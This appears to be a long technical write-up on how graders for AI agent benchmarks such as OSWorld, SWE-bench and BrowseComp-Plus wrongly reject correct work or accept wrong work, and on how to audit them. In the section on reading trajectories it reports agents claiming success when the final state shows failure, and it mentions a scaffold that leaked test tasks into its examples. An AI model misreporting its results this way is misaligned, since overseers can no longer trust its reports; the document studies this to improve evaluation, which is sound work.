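The judge must not try to solve the problem or argue for any answer other than the reference. Comparing two short answers is much easier than answering a BrowseComp question, which takes a long search. A judge that tried to answer from memory would often be wrong, and it might also be persuaded by an agent's confident explanation of a wrong answer.

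The drawback is that errors in the reference carry over into the score. A judge that follows the prompt must answer "no" when an agent answers "Matthew Modine" or correctly reports that the book's author and the actor are different people. An agent that repeats the mistaken reference gets full credit.

Small errors in the reference leave more to the judge's discretion. Under this prompt, a judge could treat "Arunma" as inconsistent with "Arumah" or ignore the difference. The *Bathys* developers used grading rules that explicitly allow minor typing errors in a name if the person is clearly the same. Their reported score also counts Modine as correct, so the same answers could score slightly lower under the other prompt.

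False negatives also distort measurements of how reliable an agent's confidence is. BrowseComp-Plus compares each agent's stated confidence with its accuracy. If an agent is 95% confident in a correct answer and the judge rejects it, the agent looks overconfident as well as wrong.

The operator can catch some of these errors by keeping the judge's verdict as the score and sending confident disagreements to a person, who checks the evidence on the web. A good place to start is with questions where several different agents agree on an answer that differs from the reference.

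### What looser matching lets through

Making the comparison more lenient can also let wrong answers pass, as WebArena shows. Zhu and colleagues found that it marked "45 + 8 minutes" correct when the reference was 63 minutes, although the sum is 53. The answer doesn't contain "63", so the pass presumably came from the LLM comparison and not from a string match. They also found that problems with string matching overstated agents' performance on WebArena by 5.2%.

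Many WebArena tasks could accept a wrong answer because they only check whether it contains the reference answer. According to *Surfer 2* (2025), a report on an agent that operates computers, 176 WebArena tasks use this kind of substring match and only 45 use an exact match. Wrong answers are most likely to pass when the reference is short. If the reference is "7", for example, a substring match accepts any answer that mentions 2017.

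The same kind of grading also rejects correct answers. These made up 21.7% of the WebArena failures that Dong and colleagues audited. In the expert-labelled runs, WebArena wrongly failed more runs than it wrongly passed, so a benchmark can understate an agent's overall performance even when its string matching accepts wrong answers on some tasks.

*Surfer 2* uses LLM judging for its WebArena evaluation, aiming to reject wrong answers that happen to contain the reference and to allow harmless differences in wording. It also corrects tasks, standardises date formats and replaces some fixed values with flexible placeholders. These changes may well be improvements, but they mean that the agent's score isn't directly comparable with scores from the original benchmark.

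Whether looser matching makes a score more accurate depends partly on how good the agent is. Suppose a strict comparison rejects 20% of correct answers and accepts no wrong ones, while a looser one rejects 5% of correct answers and accepts 3% of wrong ones:

| Agent's true success rate | Score with strict comparison | Score with looser comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 64.0% | 76.6% |
| 5% | 4.0% | 7.6% |

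The looser comparison is much better for the strong agent, which gives many correct answers that a strict grader might reject. It is worse for the weak agent, because almost all of that agent's answers are wrong, and passing even a small share of them outweighs the correct answers recovered. A grader that worked well when agents rarely succeeded may therefore need replacing as agents improve.

### How often LLM judges get short answers wrong

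Wu and colleagues checked their judge by hand on 163 randomly chosen questions. The agents had submitted an answer to 132 of them. The judge accepted 56 answers and rejected 76, and the researchers agreed with every verdict.

Finding zero errors in a sample of this size doesn't rule out a nonzero error rate. The sample had only 56 correct answers that the judge could have wrongly rejected, so the 95% Wilson interval for the false-negative rate runs from 0% to 6.4%. For the false omission rate, which is based on the 76 rejected answers, the upper limit is 4.8%. The researchers also caution that the check doesn't prove the judge is perfect.

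The result also depends on what they counted as correct. They agreed with the judge that an answer with one of two identifiers right should pass, but a stricter reviewer would have counted such passes as errors.

ExCyTIn-Bench is also an easy case for a judge. Its answers are often IP addresses, account names or long identification codes, which either match the reference or don't. According to Wu and colleagues, the judge is accurate mainly because the agent submits a single string that is easy to assess. Questions about people, organisations and places involve more aliases, translations and partial names.

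The search benchmarks in *SearchAuditor* suggest that judges do worse on such answers. The recorded failures that its annotators discarded included answers the judge had rejected only because of a difference in alias, unit, rounding or format, a mistake LLM judges are meant to avoid. The paper doesn't count these answers separately, so its data can't be used to calculate the judge's error rate.

An operator therefore needs a separate check for each benchmark and each judge. The sample should contain enough correct answers, since only those can reveal false negatives. Even if the judge makes no mistakes, lowering the upper limit for the false-negative rate to 1% takes about 380 correct answers. A smaller sample of difficult cases, such as aliases, converted units and answers with an extra candidate, can reveal faults in the judge's instructions sooner, but it can't show how often the judge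 errs on ordinary answers.

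## Final-state checks and hidden tests that accept only one solution

Many graders inspect what the agent left behind, such as a file, a database record or an application setting, or run its code against tests it hasn't seen. The wording of the agent's reply doesn't affect the score. But whoever writes the check usually has one solution in mind, and the check may reject others that follow the instruction just as well. In a human review of desktop runs, about a fifth of those recorded as failures were correct.

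### How these graders work

Each OSWorld task is a file containing the instruction, the set-up steps for the virtual machine and the evaluation criteria. In one task, the agent must make VLC the default video player. After the run, the grader checks that the setting is VLC, so the agent can pass whether it used a menu or typed a command.

Documents have more properties to compare. Another task asks for three pivot tables on a new sheet, under a heading in bold white text on blue. The grader compares the fields of the pivot tables with those in a reference spreadsheet, then checks the text, fill and font of the heading cell. Whoever wrote the grader had to choose which properties to compare. The grader can produce a false negative if it checks a property that the instruction doesn't require, and it can pass a wrong result if it ignores a required one.

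Database checks involve the same choice. *LoWAgent* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for web agents, checks whether records exist, are absent or hold certain values. If a task implies that nothing else should change, the grader also checks for unintended changes.

For code, the grader runs tests. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains how this works in SWE-bench, where each task comes from a resolved issue in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The agent gets the issue text and the code. Its change must then pass two sets of hidden tests:

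- Tests that failed before the original developer's fix and passed after it, which show that the issue is resolved.
- Tests that passed both before and after the fix, which show that nothing else broke.

A single failed test makes the reward 0. The developer submitted the first set of tests with the fix, so those tests may depend on choices that only that developer made.

### OSWorld-Verified: 34 correct runs among about 159 failures

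In *Agentic Reward Modeling*, Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026) reviewed OSWorld-Verified's verdicts because they needed reliable labels to test their own grader. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted 361 tasks, with at most 50 steps each. The benchmark's scripts passed 55.9% of the runs, or about 202.

The team checked every pass by hand and found no false positives. Two researchers who work on such agents then judged the remaining runs, roughly 159 in all. One found 37 false negatives and the other found 35. The team changed the script's result only for the 34 runs that both had identified.

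By that count, 21% of the recorded failures were correct (95% interval 16% to 28%), and the scripts had rejected 14% of all correct runs. Counting the wrongly rejected runs as successes raises the agent's success rate from 55.9% to about 65%. In Dong and colleagues' smaller sample of OSWorld failures, 14.0% were grader errors (95% interval 7% to 25%), and the two intervals overlap.

The scripts passed a much weaker agent, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, on 22.4% of tasks. The paper gives no count of false negatives for this agent, but the precision and recall figures for various judges imply between 102 and 111 real successes, compared with 81 recorded passes. So only about 8% to 11% of the agent's recorded failures were wrong. But the scripts rejected 21% to 27% of its correct runs, a larger share than for Claude.

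These rates are for the 2025 revision of the benchmark. The *OSWorld* project page has directed users to the newer OSWorld 2.0 since June 2026.

### Did the instruction allow it?

Cui and colleagues give three examples of false negatives. In the first, the agent had to identify a photo of Mount Hua in China and rename the file after the mountain. It chose "Mount Huashan.jpg", which the checking script rejected because it was not among the allowed names. The instruction clearly permits this name. "Shan" means mountain, so "Mount Huashan" is redundant, but so is "Huashan Mountain", which the script accepts.

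The second example is less clear. The task was to add a column to a table that occupied columns A and B. The agent put the new column in D, but the script checked only C. Cui and colleagues blame an ambiguous instruction, but a column separated from the table by an empty one arguably isn't part of the table. If the position matters, the instruction should specify it; otherwise, the script should search for the new column by its heading.

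In the third, the user wanted Chrome's interface in Korean, and the agent changed the language with shell commands instead of clicks. Cui and colleagues present this as a script that accepts only one route. The underlying fault is more serious, because the benchmark treats the task as infeasible. According to *Surfer 2*, human evaluators considered it impossible because Chrome showed no language selector, though the Surfer 2 agent also changed the language through the terminal. The grader for an infeasible task gives a 1 to an agent that declares the task can't be done, so an agent that completes this one gets a 0.

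Not everyone would count the shell commands as success. *CURA* (2026), a paper on runtime alarms for computer-use agents, includes a prompt that describes infeasible tasks as tests of whether the specified application and its features are sufficient. Solutions that rely on coding tools are classed as "workarounds and not genuine success". A benchmark can reasonably measure this, but the task instruction must then restrict the method. The request for a Korean interface doesn't, so the score of zero is wrong.

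The benchmark's developers had already found many faults of this kind. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) says they spent over 400 hours on checks before the first release but still received about 300 reports of problems. Fixing these took around ten people two months. One task asked for double spacing in the first two paragraphs of a document, and the grader accepted only one way of treating the empty line between them. Another asked the agent to join two CSV files but didn't specify what to do with the second header row. The developers had also marked a task to change the VS Code editor's background as infeasible because they hadn't thought of using an extension.

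XLANG Lab mostly changed the graders and left the instructions alone, which kept new scores closer to the old ones. It often added more accepted results and gave full marks for matching any of them. In other cases, it added a limit to the instruction, such as using only an application's built-in features. Lists of accepted results cover only solutions that someone has thought of, and "Mount Huashan.jpg" was still missing from the list after the revision.

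### SWE-bench Verified: serious faults in about 82 of 500 tasks

SWE-bench Verified was an attempt to remove unfair tests. OpenAI had 93 developers screen 1,699 tasks from the original benchmark. Three of them rated each task, and the most severe rating counted. They flagged 61.1% of the tasks for tests that might reject valid solutions.

In one of these tasks, a user of the scikit-learn library reports that a function ignores its "copy" setting. The hidden test requires a deprecation warning with the exact two sentences the developers had settled on in a discussion the agent can't see. OpenAI discarded 68.3% of the tasks for this or other faults and selected 500 from the rest.

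OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that many faults remained after the screening. OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because its o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team rechecked every fault they flagged.

| Main fault | Share of the 138 | Tasks |
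|---|---|---|
| Tests enforce particular implementation details | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check functions that the description doesn't mention | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other faults | 5.1% | 7 |
| All tasks with serious faults | 59.4% | 82 |

An issue in pylint, a tool for checking Python code, shows the first fault. The user wants class diagrams to include the types given in the code. The original developer wrote a helper function, "get_annotation", and the hidden tests import it by name. That name isn't in the issue, so a working solution that uses another name fails with an import error before the tests check any diagram.

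An issue in sympy, a mathematics library, is an example of the second. The developer's submission fixed three separate problems in one function, and its tests cover all three. The task description mentions only the third, so models often fixed that problem but failed the tests for the other two.

The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited, which were ones that o3 often failed and where faulty tests are likely to be concentrated. The 82 tasks are 16.4% of the full 500, which is a minimum because nobody audited the other 362. The tests for those 362 consistently accepted o3's solutions, but they might still reject a different correct solution from another agent.

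The 16.4% figure is the share of tasks that are faulty, not the share of runs that the tests wrongly failed. On a task with an unfair test, an agent may write a bad fix and deserve its zero, or it may pass anyway. An agent that solved every sound task and failed all 82 faulty ones would score 83.6%. The best published score had reached 80.9% by February 2026, but this doesn't show that nearly all the remaining failures were on faulty tasks, because GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI judged almost impossible.

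Memory explains at least some of those passes. In one task from Django, a web framework, the tests need a new parameter, "edit_only", that the description doesn't explicitly require. GPT-5.2's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from Django's release notes. OpenAI found evidence that models that had seen a problem in training were more likely to solve it, because they had information missing from the description. An over-strict test can therefore change the ranking by favoring models that remember the original fix over models that work from the description.

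OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro, but *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai et al., 2026) notes that SWE-bench Pro then needed an outside audit and repairs too. The paper also cites a finding that 26 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified had tests that accepted wrong patches, so the same benchmark can be too strict on one task and too lenient on another.

### What a checker should test

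Dong and colleagues propose that a checker should test exactly what the task statement declares. In the pylint task, a test could run the tool on the example class from the issue and look for the type in the diagram. This test would accept any function name.

Zhang and colleagues, who study how to generate checkers automatically, suggest making each check as loose as possible while still separating correct from incorrect work. For example, a check would test an error's type rather than its exact message. In the scikit-learn task, this would fix only half the problem, because the issue didn't ask for a warning.

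The rule also applies to methods. Dong and colleagues argue that if the task says to build a part with a particular workbench in a design program, checking only the finished part would credit work that didn't use that workbench.

Tests that accept every valid implementation tend to miss incomplete ones. The coding benchmark DeepSWE uses hand-written tests designed to accept any implementation with the requested behaviour. Zhang and colleagues removed one block of changes at a time from the benchmark's reference solutions, and on 36 of 106 tasks at least one incomplete version still got full marks.

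Zhang and colleagues found that, across the six benchmarks they audited, graders were more often too lenient than too strict. In Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional tasks, their language-model auditor flagged 91 faults that made graders too lenient and 29 that made them too strict, counting only faults that a second model tried and failed to refute. One grader gave full marks even if every transaction in a database was assigned to "unknown customer". Another gave a score of 0 to standard syntax for a job scheduler.

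Zhang and colleagues count weaknesses in graders, many of which they exposed with solutions built for the purpose, while Cui and colleagues count wrong scores in one agent's actual runs. This difference may explain why Cui and colleagues found 34 false negatives and no false positives, despite the weaknesses Zhang and colleagues report. A lenient grader gives a wrong score only when an agent submits an incorrect result that the grader accepts, whereas an over-strict grader can fail any agent that solves the task by a different route.

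Failures caused by over-strict checkers are also easy to blame on the agent. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), which tests coding agents on reviving old software, reports 28 defects in its own checkers, of which 24 were false negatives and 2 were false positives. The researchers had first blamed the model in 27 of the 28 cases.

### Testing a checker on several solutions

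Since an over-strict checker will usually pass the reference solution, the test set also needs correct solutions that differ from the reference and near misses, which are wrong solutions that fall just short. For the Mount Hua task, even four file names reveal the faults in two simple rules:

| File name | Correct verdict | Fixed list of names | Name contains "Hua" | Remove words for "mountain", then compare with "Hua" |
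|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Hua.jpg | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Mount Huashan.jpg | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Huangshan.jpg (another mountain) | Fail | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Original name | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |

All three rules would give the same results on the first and last names alone. The fixed list is too strict because it rejects the alternative spelling, and the obvious repair is too lenient because it accepts the near miss.

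*VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested checkers this way on a large scale. The study had 19 language models write checkers for 222 agent tasks, then ran the checkers on 4,993 hidden cases, including reference solutions, valid variants, ordinary errors and attempts to fool the checker. Depending on the model, the checkers accepted 21% to 70% of correct solutions and rejected 79% to 96% of wrong ones. This bias towards strictness matters for any benchmark that uses model-written checks.

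In the records that the team analysed in detail, 88% to 96% of the wrongful rejections came from checkers that rejected every case for their task. Running these checkers on the benchmark's reference solution would have exposed the problem immediately, but the models didn't have that solution. They had to test their checkers on solutions they wrote themselves, which often relied on the same mistaken assumption as the checker. For a Django task, one model tested its checker on a correct solution that edited a file the checker allowed. The model didn't test edits to the other files that a valid fix could change, so it never discovered that its checker rejected such fixes.

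More solutions of the same kind would not have helped. Yin and colleagues recommend tracing each condition in the checker to the instruction, the tool definitions or the environment's rules. The tester then varies something those sources permit, such as the edited file or an optional argument, and confirms that the solution still passes. The tester also breaks one real requirement in a separate case, which should fail.

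A program can generate some cases. For τ²-bench, Zhang and colleagues created near misses by removing a step from the reference solution or changing one argument, and correct variants by adding a harmless read-only call. The checkers accepted every correct variant across the 146 tasks, but in 33 tasks they also accepted at least one near miss, even though they rejected an agent that did nothing. Accepting these correct variants is weak evidence that the checkers would accept other correct solutions, because an extra read-only call changes a solution much less than taking a different route to the goal. People have to supply the more unusual solutions, or collect them from agents' runs and confirm that they are correct.

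Someone also has to confirm that solutions meant to be wrong really are wrong. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Zhang and colleagues cut short or corrupted the reference solutions in 133 ways, and the official tests accepted 44 of the altered solutions. On inspection, 34 of these still met every requirement of the task, and only 10 revealed a gap in the tests. Tightening the tests to reject all 44 would therefore have created new false negatives.

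*EngiWorld* (2026), a benchmark of professional engineering tasks, guards against bias in these judgments by fixing the expected verdicts before anyone runs the checker. The task authors label each alternative or defective solution, and a second person reviews the labels without seeing the checker's output. After repairs, the checkers accepted all 96 reference solutions in a random sample, all 80 solutions made with alternative simulation software, and all 5 alternative designs. They also rejected all 21 empty submissions. Empty submissions are easy to reject, though, and five alternative designs are few when engineers could produce many.

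## Finding false negatives among failed runs

The surest way to find false negatives is for people to read every failed run, but a large evaluation can produce thousands of them. Faster checks can narrow the search, but the runs they flag still need review because most recorded failures are genuine. If a tenth of the failures are false negatives, a model that catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 10% of the rest will flag more genuine failures than false negatives.

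### Six steps from cheap to costly

Each of the first five steps produces a list of suspects, and people decide the cases that remain.

| Step | Finds | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scan the logs for tool errors and missing grades | Blocked runs with an error message; runs the grader never scored | Quiet tool faults; correct answers the grader rejected |
| 2. List tasks that no strong agent solves | Impossible tasks; tests that accept only the reference solution | Faults that affect only some runs |
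| 3. List tasks where strong agents agree on an answer the reference rejects | Wrong or outdated reference answers | Tasks without a short answer; questions that only one agent got right |
| 4. Re-grade with a second grader and keep the disagreements | Answers rejected for wording or format | Blocked runs; wrong references, if both graders use them |
| 5. Have a model read the whole trajectory | Valid solutions the grader didn't foresee; blocked runs that need context to recognize | Anything the record doesn't show |
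| 6. Have people decide the remainder | Cases that need judgment or outside research | Faults beyond the reviewers' expertise; runs that the earlier steps never flagged |

Step 1 needs only a script. According to *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026), tool errors account for more than 50% of failed tasks in many evaluations. In one case, researchers raised performance on a cybersecurity evaluation by 10% just by installing Python packages that the default scaffold lacked. But successful runs contain tool errors too, so the script should compare how often each error message appears in passed and failed runs. It should also compute the graded fraction for every agent.

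A script can check the task file as well. Xiao and Cai (2026), in *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, audited nine benchmarks in which a model applies written rules to a case. In one of them, PolicyGuardBench, the model judges whether an agent's recorded actions broke a policy. It has 279 groups of records with identical inputs but conflicting labels. A model that always gives the same answer to the same input must therefore disagree with at least 61 of the 11,545 labels in one version of the test set. This check proves that something is wrong but doesn't show which label is right.

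Buchanan and colleagues changed 28 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 to repair them. In five of these, the pass rate rose from 15% or less to over 50%, mainly because the tests changed. Agents had often solved these five tasks, but the old tests rejected their solutions. The list of rarely solved tasks from step 2 would have included all five, but it would have been less useful for the other 23, where pass rates changed less. Some rarely solved tasks are simply hard, so the operator should replay the reference solution before suspecting the grader.

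Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, look for unusual patterns of success across models. They assume that one underlying ability explains a benchmark's scores, and they flag questions whose statistics fall outside the range this implies. For example, a question that weak models get right and strong models get wrong fits the assumption badly. In the best result across nine benchmarks, expert review found that 84% of the flagged questions were faulty, though this figure is for questions rather than individual runs.

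For step 3, agreement between different models is better evidence than repeated answers from one model. *FineVerify* ran GPT-5-mini four times on each of 200 BrowseComp-Plus questions. The most common of the four answers was correct 49.5% of the time, no better than a single run. Different models can also make the same mistake if they rely on the same web page, so the operator should also check whether their evidence comes from separate sources.

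The second grader in step 4 should be a different kind of grader from the first. An LLM judge suits answers that failed a string comparison. For code and final states, the operator could ask a model to write a new checker, but such checkers often reject correct work. Zhang and colleagues had eight coding scaffolds write checkers using the same model. The checkers from the best scaffold, their own Veritas, agreed well with the official verdicts on τ²-bench (a kappa of 0.79, counting a missing verdict as an error) but less well on Terminal-Bench 4.0 (0.47). The checkers that scaffolds did deliver erred mainly by rejecting correct solutions, so using one as a second grader would confirm many wrong zeros.

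A model that reads trajectories in step 5 must check the agent's closing statement against the tool outputs and the final state. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examines runs in which the agent reports success but the state of the environment indicates failure. These runs made up 3% of failures in τ²-bench's telecom tasks and 45% to 48% in domains where only the agent can act. On AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday app tasks, the share was 75.8% among coding agents that gave an explicit status. LLM judges were poor at spotting such cases. τ²-bench's verdicts can be wrong, so the agent may have succeeded in some of the cases from that benchmark.

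### Checking a search answer against each requirement

On a search benchmark, the reviewer has to decide whether a rejected answer fits the question, which often contains half a dozen clues. *FineVerify* divides that decision into smaller ones. The researchers designed the method to help an agent choose among several candidate answers, and then also used it to audit BrowseComp-Plus. It has three steps:

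1. A model splits the question into separate requirements.
2. For each candidate answer, the model searches for evidence on every requirement and marks it "supported", "not found" or "contradicted".
3. The candidate's score is the share of requirements marked "supported".

For $m$ requirements with judgments $j_1, \ldots, j_m$, the score is

$$s = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \phi(j_i),$$

where $\phi$ is 1 for "supported" and 0 for the other two judgments. Every candidate faces the same list of requirements, so the scores are comparable.

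In one question, the agent must find a book about an addictive substance made from a flower, whose author sold a collection of works between 2000 and 2020 that two people with the same surname paid for. The reference answer is *In the Arms of Morpheus* by Barbara Hodgson. But Hodgson's *Opium: A Portrait of the Heavenly Demon* also meets every requirement, and an agent that gave it as the answer would have received a zero.

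The researchers found this error by collecting several answers to each question and looking for questions with more than one fully supported answer. Six of the ten confirmed errors are of this kind. In three of the six, the competing answers are different forms of one name, such as "Peaceful Valley" and "Peaceful Valley Gardens", so a more lenient judge might have accepted them anyway.

In the other four errors, the agent gave the reference answer, but the check found no support for one of the requirements. For example, one question asks for a mosque within walking distance of a hospital founded after 1930, but the hospital near the reference mosque existed before 1927. The agent's run counted as a pass, so a review of only the failed runs would have missed the error. A more careful agent could still rule out the mosque because of the hospital's date and wrongly receive a zero.

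Two of the researchers inspected every flagged case, using web search when needed, and counted an error only if both agreed. They confirmed 10 errors in 200 questions, or 5% (95% interval 2.7% to 9.0%). This is probably an underestimate, because they reviewed only flagged cases, and the method can find a rival answer only if an agent proposes it.

The judgments on single requirements were accurate. In a manual check of ten answers per model, people agreed with 114 of 118 judgments by GPT-5-mini and 142 of 148 by Gemini 3 Flash. However, wrong answers also met many requirements. The models marked 43% of the requirements as supported for GPT-5-mini's wrong answers and 81% for Gemini's. Meeting most of the requirements is therefore weak evidence that a rejected answer is a false negative. A rejected answer that meets all of them, or more than the reference answer does, is worth checking by hand.

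Even that rule can miss a correct answer. One live-web question depended on which countries had the most mammography machines in 2023. The relevant page showed 2022 figures by default, and selecting another year on the page didn't change its URL. The checker checked only the default page and marked the requirement as "not found", although the answer, Finland, was correct.

### Automatic benchmark auditors

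Automatic auditors examine tasks rather than individual runs. If an auditor finds a faulty task, the operator can review all the failed runs on that task together.

*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents BenchGuard, which uses a language model to look for contradictions among a task's instruction, reference solution, grading script and environment settings. One task in ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 scientific data-analysis tasks, required a list of drugs in SMILES, a text notation for molecules. The grading script searched the output for drug names such as "Foscarnet", so an agent that followed the instruction would fail. The benchmark's creators confirmed this defect and 11 others that the audit found.

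A second test used 50 bioinformatics tasks from BixBench. Experts had independently revised 17 of these tasks, fixing 24 issues. The best single model, Claude Opus 4.6, found 13 of the issues, and five models together found 20. The five audits cost less than $15 in total but produced 383 findings, including duplicates. On the revised tasks, only 23% to 47% of each model's findings exactly matched an expert's correction.

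Tu and colleagues point out that this figure isn't the auditor's precision, because experts can miss defects too. In one task, the reference program silently dropped two samples that the instruction didn't mention. All five models noticed this, which the experts had missed. Most of the findings that matched no expert revision were weaker, though. The researchers reviewed all 272 of them and judged 24 to be strong candidates, which fell into five distinct groups of problems.

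Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, measured precision by hand. Their auditor is an agent that opens the task's files and, if available, the records of earlier runs. A useful check in its instructions is to imagine giving the prompt to five competent developers who can't see the grader's tests. The task is at fault if the tests would reject most of their solutions, but the agent being evaluated is at fault if it ignores a requirement that the prompt states clearly.

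When the auditor read only the task files, reviewers fully confirmed 73% of 56 serious faults it reported and at least partly confirmed 91%. When it also read recorded runs, reviewers fully confirmed 92% of 25 findings on SWE-bench Verified. The higher figure doesn't prove that reading runs makes the auditor more precise, because the second sample was small and came from a single benchmark, and the two 95% intervals (60% to 83% and 75% to 98%) overlap. Auditing the task files alone cost about $0.60 per task, or $200 to $400 for a benchmark of 500 tasks.

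These auditors also miss faults. Wang and colleagues' auditor found 14 of 21 issues that Terminal-Bench's maintainers had fixed. The workflow that Buchanan and colleagues used on the same benchmark had a recall of 71.4% and a precision of 57.1% against the final repairs. That comparison wasn't independent, because the workflow had helped the maintainers decide what to repair.

A better test came from Harbor-Index, which combines tasks from 29 benchmarks. Its team reviewed 34 randomly chosen tasks by hand, whether or not the workflow had flagged them, and confirmed 12 of the workflow's 14 flags. The workflow had missed an incorrect reference answer, a question with two plausible answers and a grader whose verdict could change from run to run. Two more bugs were in grading code that 13 of the tasks shared. One grader ran the agent's program twice, and the other mishandled special characters.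 An auditor that checks tasks one at a time can miss such bugs, so the operator should review shared grading code separately.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI's July 2026 audit of SWE-bench Pro is the most complete published pipeline of this kind, combining automatic filtering, investigation by agents and human review. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdraws OpenAI's earlier recommendation of the benchmark and estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken.

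An automatic filter first read the instructions, the models' attempts and the tests, and flagged 286 tasks. Two separate reviews then examined these tasks:

- In the agent-assisted review, investigator agents worked inside each task's code repository. They ran tests, studied the models' failed attempts and checked whether the surrounding code resolved an apparent ambiguity. After several independent repeats, a researcher read the summaries and made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark).
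- In the human review, five experienced software engineers assessed each task and passed disagreements on for further investigation. This review found 249 broken tasks (34.1%).

The engineers' fault categories overlapped with those from the agent-assisted review in 74% of cases. The two reviews differed most on how often tests check too little of the requested feature. The engineers considered this the main fault in 9.4% of all 731 tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review.

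OpenAI also reports that "not broken" was never the most common human label for a flagged task. This presumably refers to the 200 tasks from the agent-assisted review, since the engineers counted only 249 of the 286 as broken. If so, the agent-assisted review wrongly flagged few tasks but missed some broken ones. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that passed the first filter, so the audit doesn't estimate how many faults the filter missed.

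As with SWE-bench Verified, the 30% is the share of tasks that are faulty, not the rate of wrong zeros. Three of the four fault categories (overly strict tests, missing requirements and misleading prompts) can cause a correct solution to fail. The fourth, low-coverage tests, lets incomplete fixes pass.

The best models' pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, which could not have happened if 30% of the tasks were impossible to pass. A model that scores 80.3% fails only 144 tasks, so it must have passed at least 56 of the 200 broken tasks in the first count, or 105 of the 249 in the second. Some of these passes may be incomplete fixes. In others, the model may have guessed the unstated detail that the tests required, or remembered it from the original project. The operator therefore has to look at individual runs on a broken task before changing any scores.

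### Counting the reader's own errors

Suppose an evaluation records 1,000 failures, and 10% of them are false negatives. A model that reads the trajectories catches 80% of the false negatives and wrongly flags 10% of the genuine failures.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False negatives | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Genuine failures | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

Only 80 of the 170 flags (47%) are correct. If the operator changed every flagged zero to a one, the agents would gain 90 undeserved passes along with the 80 they earned. The score would go from 100 passes too low to 70 too high, and the number of runs with the wrong reward would rise from 100 to 110.

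People should therefore review every flag before the score changes. The reader still reduces their work from 1,000 runs to 170. But this review can't recover the 20 false negatives that the reader missed. To estimate how many there are, the operator can review a random sample of the 830 unflagged runs. A sample of 200 would contain about five false negatives. Finding five would suggest about 21 among all 830, with a wide 95% interval from 9 to 47.

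If $p$ is the share of failures that are false negatives, $c$ the share of those that the reader catches and $f$ its false-alarm rate on genuine failures, then

$$\text{share of flags that are right} = \frac{pc}{pc + (1-p)f}.$$

In the example, a perfect catch rate would raise this share only from 47% to 53%, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 10% to 2% would raise it to 82%. False alarms matter even more when false negatives are rarer. If only 2% of the failures were false negatives, the original reader would produce 16 true flags and 98 false ones.

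Requiring two readers to flag the same run reduces false alarms but misses more real cases. If their errors were independent, two readers like the one above would both flag 64 false negatives and 9 genuine failures. Models often make the same mistakes, so the second reader will probably remove fewer false alarms than this. In the BenchGuard results, 20 of the 24 issues were found by at least one of the five models, but only 11 were found by three or more.

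A reader can also appear to catch errors when it is only guessing. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) inserted known faults into correct runs of a simulated support desk, then showed a 14-billion-parameter judge only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. Four types of fault didn't change the reply, so the judge received the same text for these faulty runs as for the correct ones. It flagged 34% to 76% of the faulty runs and flagged the correct runs equally often. When told to check each step, the same model caught every fault of these types and flagged none of the 100 correct runs.

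Mohammadi's runs were short and artificial, and the judge was used to find agent errors rather than false negatives, but the same precaution applies. Before trusting a reader, the operator should measure both its false-alarm rate on failures that people have confirmed as genuine and its catch rate on correct runs that the grader rejected.

### Blinding reviewers and setting a standard of evidence

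Reviewers should give their first verdict without knowing which agent produced the run, what score it received or what other reviewers decided. Hiding the score has no effect if every run is a recorded failure, so the operator should mix in some recorded passes. This also gives reviewers a chance to notice undeserved passes. For example, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* reports that its logs revealed a TAU-bench scaffold that included actual test tasks among its worked examples.

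OpenAI's engineers judged each task from the problem statement, tests and reference solution before they saw the automatic analysis, which made them less likely to just repeat its conclusion. But every task they reviewed had already been flagged, so they may have expected to find faults. The two reviewers in *FineVerify* had the model's findings from the start, so their agreement is somewhat weaker evidence.

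Model auditors can also learn the expected verdict in advance. Buchanan and colleagues turned off web search when they tested their auditor, because users had already reported many of Terminal-Bench's defects online. In normal use they leave it on, since those reports help the auditor find defects.

Reviewers also need to agree on what counts as proof. Xiao and Cai require each finding to identify the faulty component and its version, give a complete example, trace or isolate the cause, and state the effect on scoring. In one example, a tax question from LegalBench, a set of legal reasoning tasks, had a reference answer of $259,487. A model answered $259,487.13, well within the allowed margin, but the scorer deleted the decimal point, read the answer as 25,948,713 and rejected it. The same answer passed when the researchers kept the decimal point and changed nothing else, which proves that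 the scorer caused the zero. This standard also stops bad corrections. For example, the researchers dropped one proposed label change after closer reading showed it was a false alarm.

For final-state checks and hidden tests, the equivalent proof is to run the corrected check on the stored result. The operator should also repeat the original check, in case its verdict varies by chance. Zhang and colleagues trust an official verdict only if three repeated runs agree, and they decide by hand every case where the verdict contradicts the intended label.

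*Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) sets the strictest standard for showing that a task is faulty. In this benchmark, agents write software and prove it correct in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. An agent that believes a task is faulty can submit a proof that no program could meet the specification or that the reference code is wrong. Such proofs exposed several errors that manual review had missed. The method works only if the requirements are written in formal logic, and those of most agent benchmarks are not.

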